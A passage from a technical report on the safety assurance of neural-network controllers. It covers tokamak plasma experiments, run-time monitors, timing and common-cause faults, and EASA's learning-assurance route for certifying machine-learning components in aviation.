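The paper says that the clamps "guarantee that no bad actuator commands will be executed". This is true only if "bad" means outside the fixed range. In the filter example, a clamp that allowed any *u* up to 2 would pass the request for 2 at *x* = 9, and *x* would go to 11. A clamp tight enough to be safe at *x* = 9 would limit *u* to 1, even at *x* = 2, where a step of 4 would be harmless.

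A clamp can usefully stop a network from requesting more power than a heating system can deliver, but it takes no account of the plasma's state. Full power may be harmless in one plasma and cause a disruption in another. Engineers can try to prove, for a stated model and set of states, that a filter or a Simplex fallback will keep the system safe. PACMAN's clamps come with no such claim about how the plasma will behave, so engineers could cite them in a safety case as protection against out-of-range commands but would need separate evidence that the plasma stays stable. This limitation is easier to accept on a research machine with independent protection than it would be in a power plant.

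### Missed deadlines

A correct command can be harmful if it arrives late, as the example of the delayed filter showed. The safety requirements should therefore set a deadline for every cycle and define the response when the computer misses one. In the pendulum system, the monitor checks every 2 milliseconds that the network has delivered a fresh output and treats a late one as a fault. The whole chain had a deadline of 4 milliseconds and took at most 3.976 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, so the smallest measured margin was 24 microseconds.

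PACMAN's developers aim for cycles of 5 to 50 milliseconds and rule it out for the fastest vertical movements of the plasma, which can end in a disruption in under a millisecond. Its networks share computers with other software, and Chen, Byun and colleagues measured how this affects their timing in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (October 2026). They ran 11 networks with between 3,000 and 7.8 million parameters on DIII-D's real-time computers, each for 20 seconds with random numbers as inputs. Seven of the networks ran 1,000 times a second, the others more slowly. For every cycle, the team recorded how late the operating system started it and how long it took to copy the data, run the network and return the answer.

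They compared a single core of a conventional processor with an A100, a powerful graphics processor. The smallest network responded within 3.6 microseconds on the core in 99 percent of cycles, and within 28 microseconds on the A100. The core was faster for seven of the nine networks that could run on both, including all those with up to 185,000 parameters. Graphics processors are fast when they handle many inputs at once, but a controller has only one input per cycle, so copying data and starting the calculation take up most of the time.

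Chen and colleagues then made other programs compete for the processor core with a network that estimates temperatures and densities across the plasma. The network had a deadline of 1 millisecond, and they had converted it to ordinary code with the tool that DIII-D normally uses.

| Competing programs | Priority of the network | Slowest response | Missed deadlines in 20,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
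| One | Ordinary | 0.359 ms | 0 |
| Four | Ordinary | 10.7 s | 19,935 |
| Four | Real-time | 0.343 ms | 0 |

The network was the same in every row. With four other programs competing for the core, it presumably got about a fifth of the core's time, so a 0.3-millisecond calculation took longer than the 1 millisecond available, and the network fell further behind with each cycle. Real-time priority lets the network run ahead of ordinary programs whenever it is due. Even the A100 missed 18,937 deadlines under the same load, because a program on the core still has to start each calculation.

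The result also shows that testing on a computer running little else can be misleading. With one competing process, the network was only slightly slower than alone, and nothing in its timing indicated that three more would make it useless. Someone who adds a logging program to the control computer could cause a similar failure without changing the network.

When all the networks shared the A100 graphics processor, the two largest delayed the small ones, and 8.8 percent of the cycles that run 1,000 times a second missed their deadlines. Merging all networks that run at the same rate into one program fixed this, but each of the fast ones then took 823 microseconds, and the network that forecasts bursts at the plasma's edge has a budget of 200 microseconds. Moving the fast networks to the core left the A100 idle between large calculations, so it lowered its clock speed to save power, and one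 of the large networks then missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines. Chen and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test all the networks together, at their real rates.

Even a run with no missed deadlines is limited evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, 20,000 cycles without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.015 percent, or about one miss every seven seconds at 1,000 cycles a second. A protection function would need much longer tests or a worst-case analysis.

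### Faults that reach the controller and its monitor

Run-time assurance assumes that the monitor works when the controller fails, but a common-cause fault affects both. Suppose the network and the filter from the earlier example use the same sensor, which reads 10 percent low. When *x* is 9, the filter receives 8.1 and allows a step of 0.95. It keeps allowing small steps until the reading approaches 10, when *x* is about 11.1. The machine exceeds its limit even though the filter does exactly what its designers proved it would do.

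PACMAN's input checks would not catch this fault either, since a temperature that is 10 percent low is still above zero and up to date. Besides sharing sensors, the controller that prevents instabilities and the one that adjusts density and rotation both use plasma profiles from the same neural network. If that network is wrong, both may act on the error, and the output block will detect no conflict if they request different equipment.

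Shared causes of failure also limit how much a second copy of a channel improves reliability. If each of two channels fails in 1 percent of demands, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, both fail together about once in 930 demands, rather than once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. A third identical channel would hardly help. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, report that software faults present in every identical copy are the main common-cause concern in digital control at nuclear plants, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

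*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same case for learned components and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. For the plasma network, a monitor could use a conventional rule and a separate set of magnetic coils. Two different networks trained on the same late labels would not be enough. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such checks, add that a model's own confidence can't serve as an independent check because it has the same blind spots as the model. Novelty detection isn't independent either if it reads the same faulty sensor.

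### False trips

If a monitor makes 1,000 checks a second and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false trip, the monitor will trip falsely about once every 17 minutes. Requiring three bad readings in a row removes most of the trips caused by random noise, but delays the response by two cycles. That delay is 2 milliseconds at this rate, and 40 milliseconds at a typical PACMAN cycle of 20 milliseconds.

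False trips can also make a system less safe, because people disable safeguards that annoy them. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained in which a pull-up could still avoid the ground.

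Waiting that long works for a dive because the recovery manoeuvre is simple and predictable. A plasma's response is less predictable, so a tokamak's monitor needs a wider margin and will trip unnecessarily more often. Designers can make these unnecessary trips tolerable by starting with a mild response, such as a small cut in heating, and keeping irreversible ones for later. Vu and colleagues set up their supervisor this way.

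### Operators and millisecond events

Andy Rothstein, one of PACMAN's lead developers, told Hale that a focused operator can respond "on the order of seconds". PACMAN runs about 50 cycles per second, so an operator who saw a bad command would be too late to stop it or the dozens that followed. Even if the instability warning network gave its full 200 milliseconds of notice, the beam would have to be on target before the operator had read the alarm.

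Grosvenor and colleagues include a human with override authority among their requirements for AI in safety-critical operation. For events this fast, that authority has little value unless people use it in advance. Before a pulse, they can set the clamps, thresholds and permitted plasma states. Between pulses, they can review errors and decide whether a network stays in service. During a long pulse, they can respond to slow changes, such as an overheating cooling system. A safety case that lists the operator as a safeguard should state how many seconds the operator has to act, and should not count the operator as a safeguard if that time is less than one second.

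The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) reverses the usual relationship by overriding the person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

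Pilots can still interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off, and the off switch helped them trust it. The same freedom would be dangerous in a tokamak, because an operator would have no time to check whether an alarm was false before cancelling the disruption response. It seems better to let operators stop a pulse at any time but not block a protective action that has begun, and to allow changes to the protection settings only between pulses, with a second person's approval.

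## Learned plasma controllers tested on real tokamaks

No operator can correct a learned controller within milliseconds, so laboratories have to find out most of what they need to know about it before it drives the magnets. They usually start in a simulator and work up to short experiments in which the controller acts on a real plasma.

### The 2022 experiment on TCV

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a network to control the Swiss tokamak TCV. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and is adjusted to earn a higher reward. Magnetic control on TCV normally combines several controllers with a real-time calculation of the plasma's shape. The network replaced all of these and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

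The network learned entirely in a simulator, where the reward rose as the plasma came closer to the requested position, current and shape. The team varied the plasma's pressure, current profile and resistivity over ranges taken from past experiments, and added sensor noise, delays and voltage offsets. They also stopped a run whenever the plasma entered a region where they knew the simulator was unreliable, which taught the network to avoid those regions.

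On the real machine, a conventional controller formed each plasma, then handed control to the network at a set time. In one demonstration, the network took over after 87 milliseconds, raised the current, stretched and moved the plasma, and lowered the current again. Its typical shape error was 0.75 centimetres, within the 2 centimetres the team considered reasonable. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

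The team ran the network on the tokamak without adjusting it after training in simulation. They compared the results with their targets but didn't run a conventional controller on the same tasks. The experiment therefore showed that a network trained in simulation can control a real plasma, but not whether it does so better or more safely than a conventional controller.

### What each stage rules out

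Training in a simulator eliminates controllers that fail even under the simulated physics. Engineers then test the network offline by feeding it recorded sensor readings and examining its commands, which can reveal swapped signals, wrong units and conversion errors.

Replay can't show that the control loop is stable, because a recorded plasma doesn't respond to the network. In the earlier example, a plasma's drift *x* grew by 20 percent per step without control, and the network corrected it by −0.7*x*. Suppose a faulty network has learned to correct it by only −0.1*x*. In a recording where a good controller kept *x* below 0.01, the faulty network's commands never differ from the good controller's by more than 0.006, so it looks almost perfect. If it controlled the machine, the drift would grow by 10 percent per step, and a plasma starting at 0.01 would reach the wall after 56 steps.

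Hardware tests run the program on the real control computer and rule out missed deadlines under the loads tested. In shadow mode, the network also receives live data, which can reveal a replaced sensor or a stale calibration, but its commands still have no effect. Only a restricted trial, in which the network takes over briefly or controls a few quantities, tests how the plasma responds to it. A successful trial rules out gross instability in the conditions tried. In routine closed-loop use, the network has to handle everything else in the operational domain, including faults.

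Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, followed nearly this whole sequence on MAST Upgrade in Britain. The tokamak's shape controller relies on virtual circuits. Each one is a set of coil-current changes that moves one feature of the plasma's outline and leaves the others roughly in place. Specialists normally prepare virtual circuits in advance for a few reference plasmas. The new networks predict how the plasma will respond to each coil as conditions change, and software uses the predictions to compute new virtual circuits about every 5 milliseconds. The feedback controller, its settings and the machine protection are unchanged.

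After simulations, replay and shadow runs, the team tried four closed-loop pulses. In the first, the system held three features of the plasma's shape constant until the programmed end. In the second, it followed deliberate changes of shape until a protection system for the wall probes ended the pulse at 563 milliseconds. Amorisco and colleagues attribute this to a suspected bias in the shape measurement. In the third, the system completed a difficult change to a taller plasma, but lost control of the shape when the plasma interacted with a protruding part of the wall. The pre-pulse simulation had not predicted this, and the controller was not directly regulating the feature nearest that part.

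The last pulse reached its planned end with all seven available features under control, but the plasma's shape strayed from its target twice. One of those times, two features responded to the coils in almost the same way, which makes them hard to move separately. Suppose one feature moves by *I*₁ + *I*₂ and the other by *I*₁ + 1.01*I*₂, where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are changes in two coil currents. Moving both by one unit takes *I*₁ = 1 and *I*₂ = 0. Moving only the first takes *I*₁ = 101 and *I*₂ = −100, so a small measurement error can lead the controller to request very large current changes. The team plans to damp such requests. The team did not try to show better control than the existing method, which would have required a separate series of comparison pulses.

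### Magnetic control on DIII-D without a shape calculation

DIII-D's standard shape controller reconstructs the plasma's boundary, compares it with a target and adjusts 18 coils, 4,000 times a second. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced this controller with a small neural network that computes coil commands directly from magnetic readings and coil currents. They trained each version in less than 24 hours, in a simulator that included the coils' power supplies. They switched to the network late in a pulse so that a failure would not disturb other research.

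In the first session, the experimenters extended the network's time in control from 0.5 to 3 seconds. The network kept the plasma centred even after they switched off a separate fast loop for vertical stability, but the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. The plasma was heated more than the one in the training example, and the network drove 15 percent less total current through the coils.

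Much of this was due to how the network was trained. The team had varied the starting temperatures, but its simulated plasmas had no extra heating and cooled during every run, so the network rarely trained on a plasma that stayed hot. Varying a simulator's parameters helps only if the variation covers the machine's real operating conditions. For the second session, the team held the temperature and density profiles constant within each run and scaled them by a random factor of up to four. The errors of the new networks no longer grew with pressure in the conditions tested.

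The better of the new networks usually kept the average shape error below 1.2 centimetres. The new networks usually kept the plasma's centre within 0.7 centimetres of its target, but the height of the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, was off by about 4 centimetres. Subbotin and colleagues took these figures from the last 100 milliseconds of network control in 11 pulses to exclude transients. This is a fair way to measure steady accuracy, but a safety case would most need data on the transients. The researchers give no matched comparison with the standard controller. Each network also works with only one arrangement of the coil connections, which staff can change between pulses, so someone has to check that the right network is loaded.

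### Vertical control on EXL-50U

A tall plasma tends to drift up or down, and without fast control it hits the wall. Of 251 recent pulses on ENN's EXL-50U tokamak, 38 percent disrupted, and loss of vertical control caused 77 percent of those disruptions. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network as a replacement for the machine's PID controller, a conventional design that responds to the present error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change.

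In a simulated pulse different from the one used in training, the network used about a third less voltage than the PID controller, but its time-weighted tracking error was twice as large. Adding a term that corrects for accumulated error reduced the network's error to less than half the PID controller's.

The network then controlled the plasma in more than ten real pulses and kept it stable while in control. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds of PID control with the first 100 milliseconds of network control. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, but the network used less voltage in all seven. If each controller were equally likely to use less voltage in any pulse, the network would do so in all seven by chance once in 128 times. But the PID controller always went first, so changes in the plasma during a pulse may also have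 contributed to the difference.

Using lower voltage could leave more voltage in reserve for a large disturbance, although the experiment didn't include one. The problem that motivated the experiment also seems not to have occurred. Xing and colleagues report that PID control often leaves oscillations of about 5 centimetres in some plasma shapes, but in these seven pulses PID control was already accurate to a few millimetres. In one pulse, the network's control became visibly worse as the plasma current began to fall, but the seven-pulse comparison leaves out that phase.

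### Ramp-downs and an unintended disruption on TCV

*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* deals solely with lowering the plasma current safely. The team trained a model of the ramp-down, which combined physics equations with a neural network, on 311 pulses, only five of them from the high-performance conditions of interest. They then used reinforcement learning on the model to find a schedule of current, heating and shape that avoided several instability limits. Staff programmed the schedule into the ordinary control system, so no neural network controlled the machine.

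Two pulses with the original schedule had disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes. Nine pulses tested learned schedules meant to bring the current below 40 kiloamperes before the plasma ended. An old software fault took up two of them. In another, the plasma drifted vertically out of control because a small error in its distance from the inner wall made it about ten times more unstable. The team added random errors like this to the simulator, and a later pulse ran without trouble despite similar errors.

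Between experimental days, the team retrained the model and the schedules on the new pulses, which took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. On the last day, all four pulses ended below the target current. Two started at 170 kiloamperes, 20 percent above the earlier pulses and outside the model's high-performance data. One of these lost beam heating and developed an instability that the model did not include, but it ended without disrupting.

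The reduction in stored energy at the end of the plasma was statistically significant. The reduction in current was significant only when the two debugging pulses were excluded (*p* = 0.024, compared with 0.12 with them included). The team advises caution because the samples are small and tokamak conditions drift. Retraining also limits the evidence for each new version, and the last version of the schedules was tested in only those four pulses.

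Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, returned a neural network to TCV's real-time control loop, but gave it less control than in 2022. The network sets target coil currents, which conventional controllers then track. On a symmetrical plasma shape, it balanced the upper and lower halves better than two conventional methods. On an asymmetrical shape, it did better than the standard method but worse than a specialised feedback controller. Each comparison used one pulse per method.

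In another test, an alarm correctly triggered an early shutdown with a well-controlled reduction in current, but the machine protection system misclassified the rapid fall as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption. The controller and the protection system each worked as their designers intended, but their interaction caused the failure. Good shape control does not prevent this kind of failure, and tests of the network alone could not have found it.

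### PACMAN's five applications

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes five experiments that used the PACMAN framework, whose checks and limits the previous section covered. The role of the learned component varies greatly among the experiments.

| Purpose | Learned part | What sets the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Raise pressure and form an insulating layer inside the plasma | Controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator | The network, within fixed limits on beam and microwave power |
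| Avoid tearing modes | Estimate of their probability | A threshold rule that aims microwave sources |
| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Forecast about 100 milliseconds ahead (median) | A separate controller outside PACMAN |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Detector that recognises types of wave | A proportional rule that adjusts beam power |
| Control temperature, density and rotation profiles | Compression of the profiles into about ten numbers | An optimiser that respects equipment limits |

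The paper reports all five as successful but leaves most of the detailed results to other publications. It provides better evidence that one framework can support very different controllers than it does about how reliably each one works.

A tearing mode is an instability in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect into islands that leak heat. The experiment targeted the kind that forms where a field line circles the ring twice the long way for each turn the short way. Driving current there with microwaves can prevent it. The microwave sources, called gyrotrons, normally drive current elsewhere in the plasma. Under the threshold rule, the controller aims one gyrotron at the vulnerable surface when the predicted risk passes 10 percent and a second at 20 percent, so a doubtful warning diverts only one. The controller also smooths the probability over time so that a single bad reading doesn't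 move the mirrors that steer the microwaves.

The earlier worked example required 200 milliseconds of warning, including 100 for moving the mirror, which is about how long DIII-D's mirrors take to have an effect. *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (2025) analyses one pulse without suppression, in which the prediction came shortly after 2.14 seconds and the mode appeared at 2.70 seconds, leaving about half a second to act. One pulse isn't enough to tell how often the warning would be too short.

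The 10 percent threshold also depends on a time horizon that users can change. A steady risk of 10 percent per 100 milliseconds is a 41 percent risk over 500 milliseconds, so the controller could move one gyrotron or several for the same plasma, depending on that horizon.

Aiming the microwaves early allowed operation without tearing modes in conditions that had been unstable. However, *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) found signs of renewed tearing activity later in one of the suppressed pulses, so a controller of this kind has to keep monitoring the plasma after it first suppresses the tearing modes.

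### Controllers that tolerate simulator error

Besides varying parameters and retraining between experiments, developers can train a controller against unfavourable versions of the simulator. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts a learned model of the plasma as the controller learns, so that the controller can't rely on one set of predictions. Its tokamak tests used another simulator, which the paper treats as the "ground truth". They show that the controller can tolerate the differences between two models, which may not resemble the differences between either model and a real tokamak.

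In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) changed the simulated physics more drastically. They trained one network to control an ITER-sized plasma by adjusting its current, beam heating and height. The network had to hold the stored thermal energy and the safety factor at chosen values. The safety factor measures how the magnetic field lines wind around the ring, which affects the plasma's stability. In the original simulator, the network brought both quantities within 5 percent of their targets in 85 of 100 cases.

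They then replaced the heat transport model and changed the density, the edge conditions and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs. They did not retrain the network, and its typical error rose from 3.2 percent to 5.3 percent with one alternative model and 4.3 percent with another. This is encouraging because the network evidently responded to the plasma instead of replaying memorised settings. But the simulation leaves out the delays of real coils and power supplies, and all results come from a single training run.

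In the sensor test, the target was 270 megajoules, and Choi and colleagues made the energy reading 50 megajoules too low. The network raised the heating and brought the reading back to 268, so the true energy was about 318 megajoules, 18 percent above the target. The study calls this response appropriate. It was appropriate for the reading the network received, but the overshoot makes the result less reassuring. As with the safety filter that relied on a faulty sensor, only an independent measurement would reveal the error.

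At high energy targets, the network often reached its limits on current and heating, and it held the energy close to target while letting the safety factor drift. The safety factor ended too high, which is usually more stable than too low, but the reward penalised both errors equally, so nothing in the training favoured the safer direction.

### RL4F and the limits of offline scores

Machine time is scarce, so researchers also train controllers on old recordings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) introduces RL4F, a public benchmark for comparing such methods on DIII-D data. According to a Chinese press account, 新浪科技's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器* (2026), RL4F's developers trained 25 networks on about 18,000 pulses to predict how the plasma evolves. They then ran the real commands from 5,882 pulses through this model and recorded the plasma states it predicted.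 The methods being compared learn from these artificial recordings, and the same model is then used to score the resulting controllers.

The benchmark gives every method the same data and tasks, unlike earlier studies. None of the 12 methods was best at all six tasks. The best method for controlling rotation had more than twice the error of the best method for density, and two of the more elaborate methods controlled rotation less accurately than a network that imitated past commands. A laboratory that chose a controller by its score on one task could easily get one that performs poorly on another.

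The main weakness is that an error in the model affects both training and testing. Suppose the real drift grows by 20 percent per step, but the model predicts 10 percent. A correction of −0.15*x* makes the drift shrink by 5 percent per step in the model, so the controller scores well. On the real machine, the drift still grows by 5 percent per step. Running hundreds of simulated pulses reduces the statistical error of the score but doesn't correct the error in the model.

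The scores also measure how closely a controller follows a target while the plasma current is steady. They don't cover ramp-downs, and a low average error doesn't rule out rare disruptions. The RL4F paper acknowledges that all its data come from DIII-D. The benchmark seems most useful for rejecting weak methods before anyone requests machine time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) also reports an experiment on DIII-D itself, where the model's errors don't affect how the plasma responds.

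### Better control is not yet evidence of safety

Most of these experiments measure accuracy or effort, but a safety case needs evidence of how often control fails and what happens when it does. The table applies the earlier 95 percent bound to the pulses run with learned components or schedules.

| Experiment | Pulses | Losses of control | Highest failure rate compatible with the record | What limited the harm |
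|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D shape | 11 in the published statistics | None reported | 24% | Takeover late in the pulse |
| EXL-50U vertical position | At least 10 | 0 while in command | 26% | Fixed takeover window; voltage limit |
| TCV ramp-down, final day | 4 | 0 | 53% | Schedules written in advance; ordinary controllers |
| MAST Upgrade shape | 4 | 1 | 75% | Existing controller and protection kept |

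The trials are far too small to support a failure rate as low as ITER's 1 percent disruption target, but these bounds don't mean that the controllers are bad. Like the earlier bounds, they assume independent pulses. They also don't account for how short the trials were. Ten takeovers on EXL-50U lasting 200 milliseconds each would amount to only 2 seconds of control.

Few of the trials introduced faults on purpose. To support a safety claim, a laboratory would need to remove sensors, delay commands and apply large disturbances, then record whether the fallback took over in time. It would also need to count the pulses in which the learned controller caused a protection trip. These tests don't require the network to outperform a PID controller, and a slightly less accurate network could be safer if its handover to the fallback has been proven.

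### What might transfer to a burning plasma

In a burning plasma, fusion reactions supply most of the heat, so turning down the external heating has less effect than on today's machines. Failures would also do more damage on ITER, because the energy in the magnetic field of the plasma current grows with the square of the current. At 15 million amperes, ITER would have more than ten thousand times as much of this energy as TCV at 140,000 amperes. The TCV team could learn from a pulse that drifted into the wall and try again, but ITER's operators could not treat such a pulse at full current as ordinary training data.

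The networks themselves are unlikely to transfer, since even a change of coil connections on DIII-D requires a new network. Sensors may be a further obstacle. Wang and colleagues expect that many instruments inside the vessel would not survive the neutrons in a power plant, so today's controllers would lose readings they depend on.

The methods have better prospects, especially those that leave people time to check the result. The TCV ramp-down team argues that schedules designed offline suit new machines better than reinforcement learning in the real-time loop. Engineers can inspect such a schedule before the pulse, run it through other simulators and reject it if necessary. ITER will raise its current gradually, so the team's 20 percent step is a relevant test. But going from 5 to 15 million amperes would take about six such steps, and each would need new evidence. On JET, raising the current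 by about 15 percent in one type of high-performance plasma increased the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20 to 50 percent.

Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a power plant could define a narrow range of normal operation, train the controller for that range, and leave everything outside it to the machine protection system. This suits a plant that runs the same few plasmas every day better than it suits a research machine. It also requires the controller and the protection system to use the same definition of normal operation. Staff could check this during commissioning by triggering early shutdowns at low current, where a repeat of TCV's accidental disruption would do little damage.

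## Certification routes in aviation, industry and European law

Fusion laboratories decide for themselves when a network is ready to control a plasma, but an aircraft manufacturer needs an authority's approval before a new system carries passengers. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both agencies built their methods around software that people write line by line, and they are still working out what to accept when training produces part of the software.

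### From requirement to code to test

Aviation engineers first assess how severe a failure could be. The severity determines the development assurance level: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more evidence the authority expects.

Suppose a program that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots has a requirement never to recommend one above the aircraft's certified ceiling. Engineers turn this into a more detailed requirement that the program compare each candidate altitude with the stored ceiling and discard any that is higher. A programmer writes the comparison, and testers try altitudes just below, at and above the ceiling. A reviewer can then trace the requirement to the line of code and its tests, and can also trace backwards from the code to find any code that no requirement calls for.

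Coverage measurements support the backward check by recording which parts of the program the tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every branch, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome. A line that no test reaches points to a missing test or to code without a requirement.

If a trained network replaces the program, the trace stops at the weights. No single weight stores the ceiling, and no reviewer can say which requirement a given weight serves. Coverage also stops being informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage. Their employers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters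 and Collins Aerospace, would all benefit from a workable approval route, but the technical point is hard to dispute.

Engineers can still trace requirements to much of the code around the network. For example, they can add an ordinary comparison after the network to discard altitudes above the ceiling, and trace that requirement to that line as before. They can't trace a requirement such as "recommend the altitude that uses least fuel" to a particular line, because the whole network implements it.

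### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach is learning assurance, the planned actions used to justify confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, copes with new inputs and is robust. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA sets out objectives for systems that assist or team up with people, and describes these objectives as usable but not definitive guidance.

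The process begins by identifying who will use the system and for what. For the cruise-altitude network, the supplier might define an operational domain of one aircraft type, at weights from 50 to 78 tonnes and altitudes above 20,000 feet (illustrative numbers). The supplier then writes a more detailed description for the network alone, which EASA calls the operational design domain. It gives the range and distribution of each input, for instance that the aircraft weighs more than 75 tonnes on only 2 percent of flights. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that carmakers use this term for the system-level description, so a supplier to both industries can easily confuse the two.

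In the next step, data management, the supplier derives requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels from the finer domain, and checks the data against them. If a slower conventional program supplies the labels, any fault in that program becomes a fault in the data. A random sample may also include too few rare cases. If the aircraft weighs more than 75 tonnes on only 2 percent of flights, 50,000 random flights would include about 1,000 at that weight, and the supplier may need to collect data from more of them.

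During training, the supplier records the network's architecture, the measures of success, the settings and the tools. To argue that the training process itself reliably yields a safe model, the supplier has to qualify the training tools, which means showing that they can be trusted for that purpose. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers suppliers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen model that will be used in flight.

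The supplier then verifies that model on independent data that reflect real operation. EASA asks for numerical bounds on how well the model generalises and for evidence that small disturbances don't cause large changes in its output.

Implementation moves the model onto the aircraft's computer. The supplier has to document every conversion and show that none degrades the model's behaviour, as rounding did when it pushed the plasma network's score below its alarm threshold. The code that runs the network goes through the usual software process, but that process checks each piece of software or hardware separately. Every piece can pass even if the integrated system no longer matches the trained model, so the supplier has to compare the two. If the computer changes later, the supplier has to work out which objectives to meet again.

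Finally, before the ordinary system tests, people independent of the developers review the data and the learning process. They might check that no flight appears in both the training and test sets, and that the verification covered every requirement.

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center find the early steps underspecified, because EASA states objectives without saying which methods would meet them. Their method derives the network's operational design domain from the description of intended use. They tried it on a collision-avoidance system whose precomputed table of advice is too large for certified aircraft computers. A neural network can compress the table but introduces some errors, so the design includes a conventional safeguard that preserves the correct advice. The method produced a more detailed domain than earlier studies of the same problem had. They acknowledge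 that it meets only some of EASA's objectives.

EASA also requires two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need enough technical detail to find out why a model failed, and pilots need brief information they can act on in time. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track how they reach decisions. EASA would accept partial insight into a network if other safety measures cover the remaining risk. This seems more practical, since a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong answer, but it relies more on those other measures.

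### Representative data, generalisation and robustness

A useful bound on generalisation is harder to produce than to ask for, so EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to satisfy learning assurance. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the outcome as a set of methods and tools, assessed on complex aviation use cases, and a generic development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice. EASA used the early findings in its 2024 concept paper. The project covered representativeness, generalisation and robustness, and simple arithmetic shows why the first two are difficult.

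A data set can be representative of each parameter separately and still miss most combinations of parameters. If the altitude network had ten inputs, each divided into three bands, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, so even 50,000 flights could not cover them all. The supplier therefore has to argue that some combinations never occur and that the network behaves smoothly across others.

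For generalisation, suppose the supplier tests one finished network on *n* independent flights. With 95 percent confidence,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

With 10,000 flights, the added term is 0.012, so a measured error of 1 percent supports the claim that the true error is at most about 2.2 percent. This bound holds only if the supplier finalized the network before looking at the test data.

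A bound based on the training data has to allow for every network that training could have produced. A network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000 possible versions, and the added term grows to

√((32,000 ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*n*)

With the same 10,000 flights, this is 1.05. The bound then places the true error at most 105 percentage points above the training error, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Sharper bounds exist, but the example shows why safety arguments usually rely on independent test data. Both formulas also assume that future flights come from the same distribution as the data.

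The proofs described earlier can establish robustness to small changes around a known input, such as a temperature reading half a degree too high, but they provide little evidence of how a model will behave on unfamiliar flights.

### Levels of automation

EASA classifies systems by how work is divided between the machine and the person. Its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation directors describes four levels (EASA, 2026). The sub-levels in the table follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on EASA's latest draft guidance.

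| Level | What the system does | Sub-levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | – |
| 1 | Assists a person, who makes every decision | 1A sharpens perception; 1B helps to choose |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | 2A helps with the person's goal; 2B shares a goal with the person |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | 3A alerts a person who can step in; 3B involves no person |

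The level of automation is separate from the development assurance level. A system that only advises is at Level 1, but its advice could still contribute to a serious accident if a pilot had no time to check it. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. By the same reasoning, a plasma controller that acts every few milliseconds would belong at Level 3 even with an operator in the control room, because the operator couldn't override a command in time.

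Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept learned components only below assurance levels A and B, and only if developers trained them on labelled examples before they entered service. A supplier can't claim a lower assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

### European drafts and the joint standard

Four related documents with easily confused names were in progress in 2026. The first three in the table are EASA's, and the fourth is an industry standard.

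| Document | Content | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
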